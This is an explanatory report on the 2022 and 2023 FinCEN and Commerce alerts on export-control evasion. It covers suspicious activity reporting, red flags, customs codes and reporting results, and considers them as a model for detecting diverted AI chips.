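# The FinCEN–Commerce Alerts on Export-Control Evasion as a Model for Detecting Diverted AI Chips

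## Export controls and suspicious activity reports: who does what

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. The United States applies them to many products with both civilian and military uses, including the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. Buyers who cannot get such goods legally often rely on diversion, in which someone buys the goods, supposedly for a permitted customer, and delivers them to a user or country for which the government granted no licence. The payment usually goes through a bank.

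In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) jointly asked banks to look for payments linked to export-control evasion. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, and BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs most US export controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022) that this was probably the first time the two had publicly issued joint guidance of this kind. They issued a second alert on Russia in May 2023 and a notice covering the whole world in November 2023. An alert about diverted AI chips would rely on the same two agencies and the same reports from banks.

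### Licences, codes and lists

An export licence is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. Most exports don't need one. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The EAR also cover what happens to an item after it is exported. If a US company ships a server to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to China, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own licence.

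US export controls can apply to an item even when no American is involved in the deal. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) describes the items "subject to the EAR" as including everything located in the United States, even goods only passing through, and US-origin goods wherever they are. Some foreign-made goods are also covered, namely those with more than a minimal share of controlled US content and those made with controlled US software, technology or tools. The provisions covering this last group are called the foreign direct product rules. They matter a great deal for chips because a chip made in an Asian factory can fall under US law without ever having been in the United States.

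Exporters identify controlled items by the Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A001, which covers certain integrated circuits, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; 3B001 covers machines for making chips. Goods subject to the EAR but not on the control list are called EAR99, and usually need a licence only when the destination, buyer or use is restricted.

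Customs authorities use a different number, the HS code, to classify goods for tariffs and trade statistics. Its first six digits are the same around the world. The code does not show whether an item needs a licence, and a controlled processor can share its HS code with an uncontrolled one. This is a problem for banks because the HS code is the number that shipping papers normally carry.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A listing is weaker than a Treasury blocking sanction because a bank may still hold an account for a listed company, though BIS recommends that the bank weigh the listing heavily when it rates the customer's risk. Diverters get around the list by buying through companies that are not on it. These companies are often in a transshipment point, a third country that goods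 pass through on the way to their final destination and that also handles plenty of legitimate trade.

### The agencies and the bank's two duties

BIS writes the EAR, decides on licence applications and maintains the Entity List. Its own enforcement agents investigate violations, and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases. In February 2023, BIS and the Justice Department set up a Disruptive Technology Task Force to keep advanced technology, including AI chips, away from hostile states, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts in its note on the November 2023 notice.

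FinCEN's authority comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial institutions to keep certain records and file certain reports. FinCEN has no say over export licences. It therefore had a legal channel for bank reports that BIS lacked, but not BIS's knowledge of which goods and buyers mattered.

Banks have duties besides reporting. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone, including foreign banks, from financing or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, which investigators may infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The prohibition is old, but according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, the October 2024 guidance appears to be the first time BIS has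 formally indicated that it might take enforcement action against banks.

### When a bank must report

The document that a bank files is a suspicious activity report, or SAR. The governing regulation, which the online Code of Federal Regulations carries as *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. A bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any one of the following:

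- The transaction involves funds from illegal activity, or serves to hide funds or assets from illegal activity, as part of a plan to violate or evade any federal law or regulation.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort that this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

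Paul, Weiss gives the usual reason that export-control evasion calls for a SAR, which is that a SAR is due on any plan to evade a federal law or regulation, and the EAR are federal regulations. That reading is slightly generous, because the SAR regulation refers to funds or assets that come from illegal activity. A smuggler's resale profits easily fit that description, but a buyer's first payment for a server, made from an ordinary company account, may come from legal sources.

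The gap is smaller in practice. A payment for smuggled goods will often look wrong for the customer, which is enough by itself to justify a report. Federal bank regulators also have their own SAR rules. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the bank examiners' manual published by the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, summarises them. The rules require a bank to report suspected crimes of $5,000 or more if it can identify a suspect, $25,000 or more if it cannot, and any amount if an insider is involved. Wilful export-control violations are crimes, so these thresholds apply to them. A bank may also file a report voluntarily in any case.

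The bank's suspicion also does not have to be correct. Steptoe's *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions* notes that a transaction can be reportable even if it does not violate the EAR. The government is responsible for investigating the underlying crime.

The $5,000 threshold may rise. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was working on increases, but he announced no new figure. An increase would hardly matter for AI hardware, since a single server costs many times the current amount.

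### The life of one report

In a hypothetical case, a small computer dealer in New Jersey has for years received payments of a few thousand dollars each from local schools. One day it receives $1.8 million from a trading company in Singapore.

The bank's monitoring software will probably flag the wire. The simplest systems apply one rule, such as listing every transfer above a set amount. Others combine several rules, or compare the payment with the customer's history and the activity of similar businesses. A bank employee could also notice the wire, perhaps after reading a government advisory. An alert can help at this stage because the bank can turn its contents into software rules or a checklist for staff.

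An analyst then reads the customer file, reviews earlier transactions and searches the web for the Singaporean company. She may find an ordinary explanation, such as a new line of business that the dealer told the bank about last year. If she doesn't, she passes the case to an officer or committee with authority to decide whether to file. FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process. The manual also advises banks to record their reasons for not filing, but that advice is out of date. FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that banks are not required to do so.

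The bank has 30 calendar days to file, counting from the day it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, up to a limit of 60 days in total. According to FFIEC, the period begins when a review leads the bank to conclude that the transaction is suspicious, not when software flags it, and the review need only take a "reasonable period of time". A SAR can therefore easily reach the government two months or more after the money moved, by which time a server may be in another country. For violations that need immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement.

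The analyst files the report electronically. The form has fields for names, accounts, amounts and types of activity, and a free-text narrative where she explains what looked wrong. She can attach a spreadsheet of transactions. If an alert applies, she also enters its key term, such as FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, so that investigators can find every report linked to that alert.

The report then enters FinCEN's database, which authorised agents can search by name, account or key term. Crowell & Moring explain that banks may give SARs directly only to certain law enforcement agencies and to the regulators that supervise them under the Bank Secrecy Act. BIS is not one of these, so it has to get the reports through FinCEN. BIS agents have used them as leads and as support for adding companies to the Entity List.

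If the Singaporean payments continue, the bank may file again. Many banks follow an optional schedule in which they file a first report on day 30 and a second on day 150, with the second covering the 90 days after the first filing. The 2025 answers clarified that banks need not review the customer separately for this purpose, as long as their ordinary controls would detect further suspicious activity.

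The dealer must not learn about the report, so no bank or bank employee may disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and must tell FinCEN. Government officials are under a similar ban, except where their official duties require disclosure. The dealer cannot successfully sue the bank for reporting or for not disclosing the report. The bank keeps the SAR and its supporting documents for five years and gives the documents to investigators on request. Because SARs are secret, outsiders can judge an alert only from court cases and whatever totals FinCEN publishes.

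FFIEC's *Trade Finance Activities*, another chapter of the examiners' manual, states that a bank is not expected to halt a trade merely because it warrants a SAR. After a SAR, however, BIS may give the bank enough further information for it to have "knowledge" of a violation. Under General Prohibition 10, BIS then expects the bank to stop servicing the goods in question, if necessary by closing the account. BIS asks banks to screen before payment only against certain lists of especially risky parties, and otherwise accepts that they will review transactions afterwards.

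### What the bank can see of a sale

BIS officials often point out that every export has a related financial transaction; MassPoint, a law and advisory firm, quotes them as saying "every single one". But how much a bank can see of the goods depends on how the parties chose to pay.

A bank sees the most about a sale when payment is made under a letter of credit. The buyer applies for the credit, and the buyer's bank issues it, promising to pay the seller once the seller ships the goods and presents specified documents. A bank in the seller's country usually passes the credit on to the seller. The documents are typically an invoice, a transport document and any certificates the credit requires. Bank staff have to read them because payment depends on them, so they can see a description of the goods, the quantity, the price, the route and the consignee, and sometimes an HS code or a copy of an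 export licence. They can notice that a paper company is buying computer equipment, or that two documents describe the same cargo differently. But they can't inspect the goods, so if a seller writes "computer parts" on every document, the documents will be consistent without helping the bank identify what was shipped.

A bank that gives an exporter a credit line lends it money to buy or build goods before the foreign customer pays. The bank may never see the papers for an individual shipment, but it has good reason to learn what the exporter sells, to whom, and where its supplies come from. It can also ask questions while the exporter still wants the loan. If a customer is on a BIS restricted-party list and trades in items subject to the EAR, BIS suggests asking it to certify that it has adequate export controls. A bank that wants proof of a licence must get a copy from the customer, because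 BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists.

With a wire transfer, the bank has little more than a payment message. The exporter's own bank can at least compare the message with what it knows about its customer. A US bank that passes on a dollar payment between two foreign banks, a service called correspondent banking, often knows neither the buyer nor the seller. It sees their names, perhaps their addresses, the amount, and a memo line that may mention goods. For transfers of $3,000 or more, US rules require banks to record and pass on identifying details about the parties, but not a description of what the money buys. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The lower threshold would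 not have given banks any information about chips either. If a company in Malaysia resells a server to one in China and takes payment in renminbi, there may be no US bank involved.

Most wires for goods settle sales on open account, which give banks the least information. The seller ships the goods, invoices the buyer directly, and waits for an ordinary transfer. No bank has promised to pay against documents, so no bank has a reason to ask for them. The transfer may come weeks after the shipment, cover several invoices, or come from an affiliate of the buyer. If the New Jersey dealer sold this way, its bank saw a Singaporean name, $1.8 million, and possibly an invoice number. The bank could not tell from the message whether the payment was for AI servers or office laptops, but it does know that the dealer normally sells to schools.

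## What the 2022 and 2023 alerts told banks to look for

Banks usually see a name, a country and an amount, but seldom the goods. FinCEN and BIS tried several ways to address this over about sixteen months. Their June 2022 alert listed goods and countries of concern. The May 2023 alert switched to customs codes and added a date after which certain trade should look unusual. The November 2023 alert widened the scope from Russia to the whole world and mentioned AI chips by name, but left out the codes and the date.

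### June 2022: goods, countries and 22 red flags

The first alert, FIN-2022-Alert003 of 28 June 2022, has a table of goods, a list of countries, a list of red flags and instructions for filing. Seven weeks later, BIS's *Commodity, End-user, and Transshipment Country Red Flag FAQs* (2022) repeated the table and both lists for exporters and explained where the entries in the table and the country list came from.

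The table has sixteen kinds of goods, each with one or more ECCNs. The goods range from breathing systems and marine thrusters to integrated circuits and machines for making chips. BIS chose them based on past and current trends in Russia's purchases for its defence industry. Russian companies could easily get most of these goods before the invasion, but afterwards exporting any of them to Russia or Belarus required a licence.

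The alerts were easier to write than similar alerts for AI chips would be. BIS later told banks that nearly all foreign-made microelectronics and integrated circuits fall under the EAR when bound for Russia, Belarus or Iran. An analyst who learned that a box of chips was going to Russia therefore hardly needed to know how powerful they were, whereas the specifications of an AI accelerator determine whether it is controlled at all.

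The ECCNs in the table were probably not much use to banks. Exporters use them, but invoices and payment messages often don't include them. The plain names beside them ("cameras", "GPS systems") gave analysts more to search for.

The country list has 18 transshipment points. Six are former Soviet republics (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Georgia and Armenia), four are in East and South Asia (China, Taiwan, Singapore and India), three are in the Middle East (Turkey, Israel and the United Arab Emirates) and three are in Latin America (Mexico, Brazil and Nicaragua). The other two are Serbia and South Africa. To compile the list, BIS relied heavily on export and re-export data and also used what its compliance staff had noticed in the field. Some of these countries are among the largest trading partners of the United States, so a bank that examined every payment from all 18 would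 spend nearly all its time on legitimate trade. BIS also pointed out that controlled American parts may lawfully go to these places to be built into other products. The list is therefore useful only in combination with other information. It would also need changing for AI chips, because China appears on it as a transshipment point but is the main destination of concern for chips.

The 22 red flags vary in subject and specificity. Several concern ships and two concern luxury goods. One flag, that the nature of the customer's business, its products and its location "pose additional risks", is so general that it is hardly an observable fact. A much more specific flag describes a company that displays a certificate from Russia's security service, the FSB, allowing it to work on state secrets. BIS added that such certificates usually appear on the Russian-language version of the company's website.

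One of the better flags is aimed at card issuers. It describes large purchases of low-tech goods from electronics wholesalers and parts dealers, including purchases on business credit cards, especially when the same buyer also pays shipping companies. Thousands of ordinary repair shops fit this description, so the flag begins with the condition "When combined with other derogatory information".

Some flags in the alert for banks also help compliance officers by indicating which part of the bank is likely to come across the suspicious activity. Two refer to transactions identified through correspondent banking, and one refers to the checking or foreign exchange accounts of American merchants who trade in electronics. BIS took those words out of the version for exporters, who have no use for them, but kept the suspicious facts the same.

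### May 2023: nine customs codes

The second alert, FIN-2023-Alert004, came out on 19 May 2023. FinCEN's accompanying press release, *Supplemental Alert*, lists the additions: export restrictions introduced since the first alert, descriptions of evasion methods, nine HS codes and more red flags. The two agencies withdrew nothing from the June 2022 alert and asked banks to read the two sets of flags together.

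These are the nine codes:

| HS code | Goods |
|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips |
| 8542.33 | Amplifier chips |
| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits |
| 8517.62 | Equipment that receives, converts and sends data, including switches and routers |
| 8526.91 | Radio navigation equipment |
| 8532.21 | Tantalum capacitors |
| 8532.24 | Multilayer ceramic capacitors |
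| 8548.00 | Electrical machinery parts that have no heading of their own |

The evidence for this list came from the battlefield. According to BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), goods under these codes have many commercial uses but have also been found in Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine. This is unusually good evidence for a financial alert because it shows that the goods reached the forbidden user, whether or not anyone noticed a strange payment. AI accelerators in a Chinese data centre leave no wreckage to collect, so a chip alert would need some other proof of what is getting through.

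The move from ECCNs to HS codes gave banks numbers that they actually come across, but HS codes are less precise. Code 8542.31 covers washing machine controllers as well as the most powerful processors, so a bank that sees it learns only that someone is trading in chips. As with the countries, the bank needs a second fact to judge whether the trade is suspicious.

BIS expanded the list to 38 codes in July 2023, working with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. In September it added seven more, including bearings for heavy vehicles and antennas for navigation systems, according to BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion* (2023). By February 2024 the list had 50 codes. BIS sorted them into four tiers, with the original nine in Tiers 1 and 2. Tier 1 holds the four kinds of integrated circuit, which Russia needs for precision-guided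 weapons and can't make well enough itself. Tier 2 holds the other five, for which Russia may have some production of its own. Tiers 3 and 4 hold other electronic parts, mechanical parts such as ball bearings, test equipment and machine tools.

This expansion added computers to the list. The 2024 version puts 8471.50, for computer processing units, in Tier 3 and 8471.80, for certain other computer units, in Tier 4. According to the list, some goods under the 50 codes have the ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips. The list therefore already covers some AI hardware, although the codes were chosen with missiles and drones in mind.

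A longer list catches more goods, but it is harder to tell which ones need the most attention. BIS seems to have been aware of this, because it kept asking for the most care with the original nine codes. It advised exporters selling those goods outside the coalition of countries with matching controls to get written assurances from the buyer, and suggested a signed certification. It mentioned only in a footnote that exporters could do the same for all 45 codes then on the list. The coalition has 39 members, according to *Exporting Commercial Goods*, guidance from the Export Enforcement Five (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States).

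The May alert advised banks to look more closely at new foreign customers that trade in goods under these codes. A bank should check when the company was founded, who will use the goods and for what, and whether the company's address and website fit its supposed business. A bank that finances exports can often find this information in documents it already holds, such as end-use certificates and contracts, but one that only passes on wires has to ask for it.

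In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks check customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. Commercial data firms sell such lists, and the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the UK-based Open-Source Centre, publishes one for free. The lists are drawn from trade data that include HS codes, so they already link goods to companies. The bank only has to compare names, which its software routinely does.

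### The start date

The most original part of the May alert is a date. FinCEN and BIS described three patterns among importers in countries outside the coalition that suggested diversion:

- The company had never received US exports before 24 February 2022.
- The company had received US exports before that date, but nothing under the nine codes.
- The company had received goods under the nine codes before that date, and its imports then rose sharply.

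On 24 February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States began to impose the new controls. Before then, a Russian factory could usually buy these parts directly and had little reason to go through a trading company in a third country. A trading company that began buying the parts soon after the invasion might therefore be supplying Russian factories that could no longer buy them directly. BIS could look for such companies in US export records, which show who received what and when.

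The three patterns correspond to the three histories an importer of these goods could have with US exports: none, a history with other goods, or a history with the same goods. A diverter who knows that young companies attract attention can buy an old one, but an old furniture importer that suddenly orders processors fits the second pattern. If the diverter uses an established electronics dealer instead, the extra orders may fit the third. A company that already bought these parts and now sends some of its usual quantity to Russia fits none of the patterns.

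Four of the nine new red flags refer to 24 February 2022. One concerns payments for defence or dual-use products from a company formed outside the coalition after that date. Another concerns a new customer, also formed outside the coalition after that date, that trades in goods under the nine codes. The other two concern existing customers that, after that date, begin to receive such goods or receive many more of them.

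Suppose a trading company registers in Istanbul on 14 March 2022, eighteen days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In June 2023 it wires $240,000 to an electronics distributor in Texas. The distributor's bank knows nothing about the Turkish company except what is in the payment message.

The bank's software can detect that the money comes from Turkey, which is on the list of 18 and outside the coalition. The message doesn't give the company's date of incorporation, so an analyst looks it up in the Turkish trade register and finds 14 March 2022. That date settles whether the company fits the first of the three patterns without customs data, because a company that did not exist before 24 February cannot have received exports before then. The analyst then asks the distributor for the invoice, which lists processors under 8542.31. The payment now fits the flag for dual-use purchases by companies formed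 after the invasion.

None of this proves that the chips are going to Russia. If the Turkish company is the new purchasing arm of a washing-machine manufacturer, and the quantities match its production, the analyst can record that and close the review. If its website shows no products and the distributor cannot say who will use the chips, she has good grounds to file a SAR.

Without the date, the flag would have used a phrase like "a newly established company", and each bank would have had to decide how new that is. Many would have chosen a one-year cutoff, which would have missed the Istanbul company because it was fifteen months old when it paid. Two analysts might also have disagreed about whether the company was new, but with the date they can both see that it was founded in March 2022, after the February 2022 cutoff.

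The date also sets a fixed baseline for judging a "sudden increase". For example, a dealer in Kazakhstan might buy $400,000 of chips from American suppliers in 2021, then $1.6 million in both 2022 and 2023. Monitoring software that compares each year with the one before would flag the dealer in 2022 but not in 2023, because any diversion in 2022 would already be part of the baseline. Software that compares each year with 2021 would flag the dealer both times, since purchases remained at four times the 2021 level.

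The alert gives a date but doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as "significant", so each bank has to pick its own threshold. A bank also sees only the payments that pass through it, so it has to guess from account history at the patterns BIS found in export records. If the Kazakh dealer used another bank in 2021, its 2022 payments will look like those of a new business.

The date also becomes less useful over time. In June 2023, "formed after 24 February 2022" meant a company less than sixteen months old. By the end of 2026, it includes companies almost five years old, most of which have no connection to the war. A drafter who uses a start date should probably add an end date, or limit the red flag to companies that began trading in the goods within a year or two of the new controls.

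The other five flags in the May alert are not tied to a date. They are a customer who won't say who will use the goods, small payments from one buyer's foreign account to several similar suppliers, goods consigned to a business that would have no use for them (such as a mail centre), overpayment, and names or addresses that resemble those on a restricted-party list. All but the small-payments flag reappeared in some form six months later.

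### November 2023: the whole world, and AI chips by name

FinCEN and BIS issued the third document, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (FIN-2023-NTC2), on 6 November 2023. The notice covers export-control evasion worldwide, except evasion for Russia, which the two earlier alerts continued to cover. The agencies wrote that they were building on the success of those alerts in producing suspicious activity reports. FinCEN had already published an analysis of those reports.

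It has 13 red flags, and about eight of them rework earlier ones. The new ones concern:

- purchases under a letter of credit in which the goods go to the issuing bank on paper and the documents don't name the end user;
- telephone numbers whose country code doesn't match the destination;
- an item that "does not fit the purchaser's line of business";
- a supposedly civilian buyer whose address is a military site or shares one;
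- open-account payments that involve transshipment points or sensitive technology.

Because it applies worldwide, the notice lacks most of the details that made the May alert easy to test. It has no HS codes and names no transshipment points, referring readers to BIS's website for the latter. It also has no start date, which would have been hard to set because controls on Iran, North Korea and China began at different times and have changed often. Two of the flags mention a "country of concern", but the text doesn't list the countries. Most of these flags require much more judgment from the analyst than checking whether a company was founded before February 2022.

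The first half of the letter-of-credit flag describes a great deal of normal trade. Banks that issue letters of credit often want the transport document made out to their order, because control of the goods is their security if the buyer doesn't pay. The second half, the missing end user, is more useful for detecting evasion.

The important part for AI hardware is a box on the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS runs with the Justice Department. In it, FinCEN and BIS told banks to review any descriptions of goods they had, and listed six kinds of technology to scrutinise. The first is advanced semiconductors, including "logic/artificial intelligence (AI) chips", along with the equipment and software for making them. The second is supercomputer hardware, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that most AI models run on. The others are quantum technologies, hypersonics,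 military bioscience and advanced aerospace technology.

US banks have therefore had an official request to look out for AI chips since November 2023, but the request has little detail. The box has no product names, performance thresholds or prices, and the term "GPU" covers gaming cards as well as data-centre accelerators. Banks could still tell from the request that investigators would be interested in their reports. The strike force had teams in twelve American cities, each with BIS export-enforcement agents, FBI agents, Homeland Security investigators and a federal prosecutor. FinCEN said in its announcement that BIS was giving priority to cases about advanced technology.

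One flag links the goods to payments. It applies to open-account transactions when the payment involves known transshipment jurisdictions "and/or the products listed in payment memos" match a disruptive technology or the US control list. If either condition is enough, the flag covers every open-account payment connected with Singapore or Dubai, which is an enormous amount of trade. If both are necessary, it catches only payments whose memos name the product, such as a wire from Singapore marked "GPU servers", and a careful smuggler would write an invoice number instead. The flag addresses a real weakness, since open-account payments hide the goods from the bank, but the bank still has to identify the goods from those payments.

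Lawyers thought the notice was broad. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings* (2023) concluded that banks should apply some degree of enhanced due diligence to many customers in international trade. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* advised companies to work the flags from all three documents into risk assessments, staff training, current investigations and reviews of past transactions. These are sensible uses for flags that call for judgement, and they suggest that the notice was more useful to compliance staff than to programmers writing detection software.

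### What a bank has to know to use the flags

The three documents contain 44 flags, counting repeats. The table groups them by the main kind of fact that makes each one suspicious. Many flags depend on more than one kind, so the count for each kind is approximate.

| What the bank must know | June 2022 | May 2023 | Nov. 2023 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the parties are | 6 | 4 | 6 | A party has "little to no web presence" |
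| How the money moves | 4 | 1 | 3 | The payment comes from a transshipment point |
| What the trade documents show | 4 | 1 | 2 | The freight forwarder is also the final customer |
| What the goods are or cost | 2 | 3 | 2 | The buyer is "significantly overpaying" |
| Facts about Russia | 6 | 0 | 0 | The company works on "special purpose projects" |

More than a third of the flags concern the identity of the parties, which suits banks because they already have to know their customers. Some of these flags are easy to automate. Every large bank already has software that compares names with sanctions lists, and the bank can add BIS's lists to it. The software can also compare addresses to find companies that share a building with a listed one, though in a large office block this will also flag unrelated tenants. It can compare a telephone number's country code with the destination if the bank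 has both. Software can't easily assess whether a company's website is convincing, and it can't determine whether a customer who gave a vague answer was being evasive.

Some of the payment flags are harder to automate than they seem. A rule can quickly pick out a payment from a listed country, but a "last-minute change in payment routing" is harder to detect because the bank normally sees only the payment that arrived, not the one the parties originally planned. The bank may notice if an earlier message was cancelled, or if invoices that a Chinese company always paid are suddenly paid from Malaysia. Small payments to several similar suppliers stand out only if one bank can see most of them, and a buyer can prevent that by choosing suppliers with different banks.

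Flags about trade documents work mainly for letters of credit, where bank staff read the documents. Flags about goods have the same limit and also require expertise, since a bank can't tell that a customer is overpaying unless it knows the product, the quantity and the market price. A bank that lends to electronics dealers may know these things, but a correspondent bank in New York won't.

The Russian flags are the most specific, and some of them are well suited to automated searches. BIS listed abbreviations that often appear in the names of Russian state companies, such as FGUP for a state enterprise and GK for a state corporation. Software can also search websites and business registrations for "special purpose projects," a phrase that sounds harmless in English but typically means military work in Russian company records. Flags like these depend on knowing how companies in a particular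 country describe themselves. When the agencies expanded their guidance worldwide in November 2023, they dropped these flags and added nothing comparable for any other country.

All three documents warn banks not to treat a single flag as proof. In October 2024, however, BIS singled out four flags that "demonstrate a high probability of evasion", and awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge under the EAR. If a bank finds one of these flags after a payment and cannot explain it, BIS recommends that the bank refuse further transactions with the parties involved. The four flags are a customer's refusal to give details, a match or near match with a name on a restricted-party list, an address shared with a listed party or identified by BIS as high-risk, and a last-minute change in payment routing away from a country of concern.

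BIS also tightened some of the wording for this purpose. In the 2023 notice, the first of these flags covered a customer who "lacks or refuses to provide details". The 2024 version has only "refuses", so it no longer covers a small distributor who doesn't know the end user. The flag about listed companies no longer mentions shared ownership but keeps the shared address, which is easier to check. The tighter wording makes sense because these flags can expose a bank to liability, while a flag that only starts an inquiry can be looser.

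A bank can clear such a flag by establishing that the item isn't subject to the EAR, that the restriction on the listed party doesn't apply to it, or that a licence or licence exception covers it. The bank may normally rely on what its customer says, unless it has reason to think the customer is lying.

### What to write on the report

The filing instructions are perhaps the most important part of the documents, because they determine whether an investigator can find a report later. They barely changed between June 2022 and November 2023. A bank puts the key term in the short note to FinCEN in field 2 of the SAR and again in the narrative. It also ticks box 38(z), "Other Suspicious Activity", and writes in the kind of activity, which for the November notice is "Export Evasion". If it can, it gives an industry code for the product in field 45(z) and the method of payment in field 46.

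The key term for Russia is FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. The May 2023 alert kept it, so a search for that term finds reports filed in response to either alert. The term for the rest of the world is FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. A bank that suspects a Russian connection but isn't sure should use both. The bank often sees only the first stop on the route, and using both terms spares the analyst from guessing the final destination. Both terms were still on FinCEN's list of current key terms in July 2026, which marks withdrawn advisories as "rescinded".

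The industry code is less well chosen. It comes from the North American Industry Classification System, which classifies businesses, not products, so an AI accelerator and a cheap memory chip would both get the code for semiconductor manufacturing. An investigator who wants reports about AI accelerators has to search the narratives for product names, and can miss reports if the bank didn't know the names or misspelled them.

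FinCEN and BIS asked banks to include in the narrative all available information on the products, the accounts and locations, the companies' owners, the transport firms and the other banks involved, as well as any shipping and trade-finance papers. Two banks that each see part of a scheme can file a single report together. Businesses that aren't banks can also file reports. A dealer who receives more than $10,000 in cash must file Form 8300, and may file one voluntarily for a smaller amount that looks suspicious. FinCEN and BIS asked these filers to tick the box for a suspicious transaction and put the key term in the comments.

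Banks can also report suspected evasion directly to BIS through a web form, an e-mail address or a hotline. This is quicker than waiting for BIS to find a SAR in FinCEN's database, but it does not replace the SAR.

When the agencies announced the second key term, Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at Commerce, said it would result in more investigations and more additions to the Entity List. FinCEN said the term was for marking reports on evasion unrelated to Russia's war. That category is so wide that a report about AI servers on their way to China carries the same term as one about aircraft parts for Iran. Whether chips should have their own term depends partly on how hard it is to pick out the chip reports afterwards.

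## What reporting the alerts produced

FinCEN published an analysis of the Russian reports on 8 September 2023, just over fourteen months after the first alert. The analysis appears to be the only detailed public account of what banks filed in response to any of the three documents. Officials have since released a few totals but have said much less about what the reports led to.

### The first 333 reports

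For *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, FinCEN analysts searched the database for reports with the key term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in either the fixed field or the narrative. The search covered reports filed from 28 June 2022, the day of the first alert, to 12 July 2023. It found 333 reports, which together described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity.

That is about six reports a week. American institutions filed about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), so roughly one SAR in 14,000 carried the term. The average report concerned $3 million and named five subjects, meaning the people and companies the filer lists as involved. FinCEN gave no median, so a few very large reports may account for most of the billion dollars.

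Banks and credit unions filed 96% of the reports. Most of the rest came from holding companies and financial technology firms. Money services businesses, such as remittance companies and check cashers, filed very few, which is unsurprising since companies that buy industrial electronics pay by bank transfer.

The 333 reports named 1,795 subjects. These are the ten most common countries in the subjects' addresses:

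| Country or territory | Subjects |
|---|---|
| United States | 976 |
| Russia | 322 |
| China | 130 |
| Hong Kong | 126 |
| Turkey | 49 |
| United Arab Emirates | 43 |
| United Kingdom | 33 |
| Canada | 30 |
| Singapore | 30 |
| Cyprus | 17 |

The United States ranks first largely because American banks know the most about their own customers. An exporter can be named as the subject of a report even if a foreign buyer deceived it.

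The 333 reports named an average of almost one Russian subject each, although some probably named several and others none. In many cases, therefore, the bank could see a Russian party. A careful diverter would hide that party from the bank, so the reports probably overrepresent careless schemes.

The table also differs from the list of 18 transshipment points in the June 2022 alert. Only China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are on both, unless one counts Hong Kong separately. The United Kingdom, Canada and Cyprus are in the table but were not on the list. Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion* noted that trade data had drawn attention to Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, whereas the banks' reports more often involved China and Hong Kong.

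Both sources can be right, because goods and money don't have to take the same route. A shipment may enter Russia through Kazakhstan while the company that pays for it banks in Hong Kong. FinCEN found that payments often passed through correspondent accounts at American banks. BIS had relied heavily on export and re-export data for its list of countries. An alert for chips should probably also list the places that payments come from.

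### What the banks noticed

Most of the companies in the reports had some connection to electronics. Many of the American companies made or sold microelectronic components, imaging technology, electronic filters or electromechanical instruments. A second group dealt in industrial machinery and supplies, such as gas compressors, tungsten rods and plumbing equipment.

These categories describe the companies, and only indirectly the shipments. The transaction details usually did not specify the item, so banks worked out a company's line of business from its customer file, web research or invoices. This information was good enough for Russia but would be much less useful for AI chips, where the exact product matters.

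Some reports concerned professional services supplied to Russia. Export controls generally don't cover services, but FinCEN noted that Treasury sanctions might, so the key term also brought in some reports of possible sanctions violations.

Three of FinCEN's examples show that banks sometimes needed little information to notice a suspicious pattern. In the first, an American manufacturer of parts for fluid transfer systems received wire transfers from Russian companies between December 2021 and October 2022, then from a company in Central Asia between October 2022 and January 2023. The bank could see this switch in its customer's payment history without knowing anything about the parts. A bank could spot the same pattern in a server dealer's account, even if every sale was on open account.

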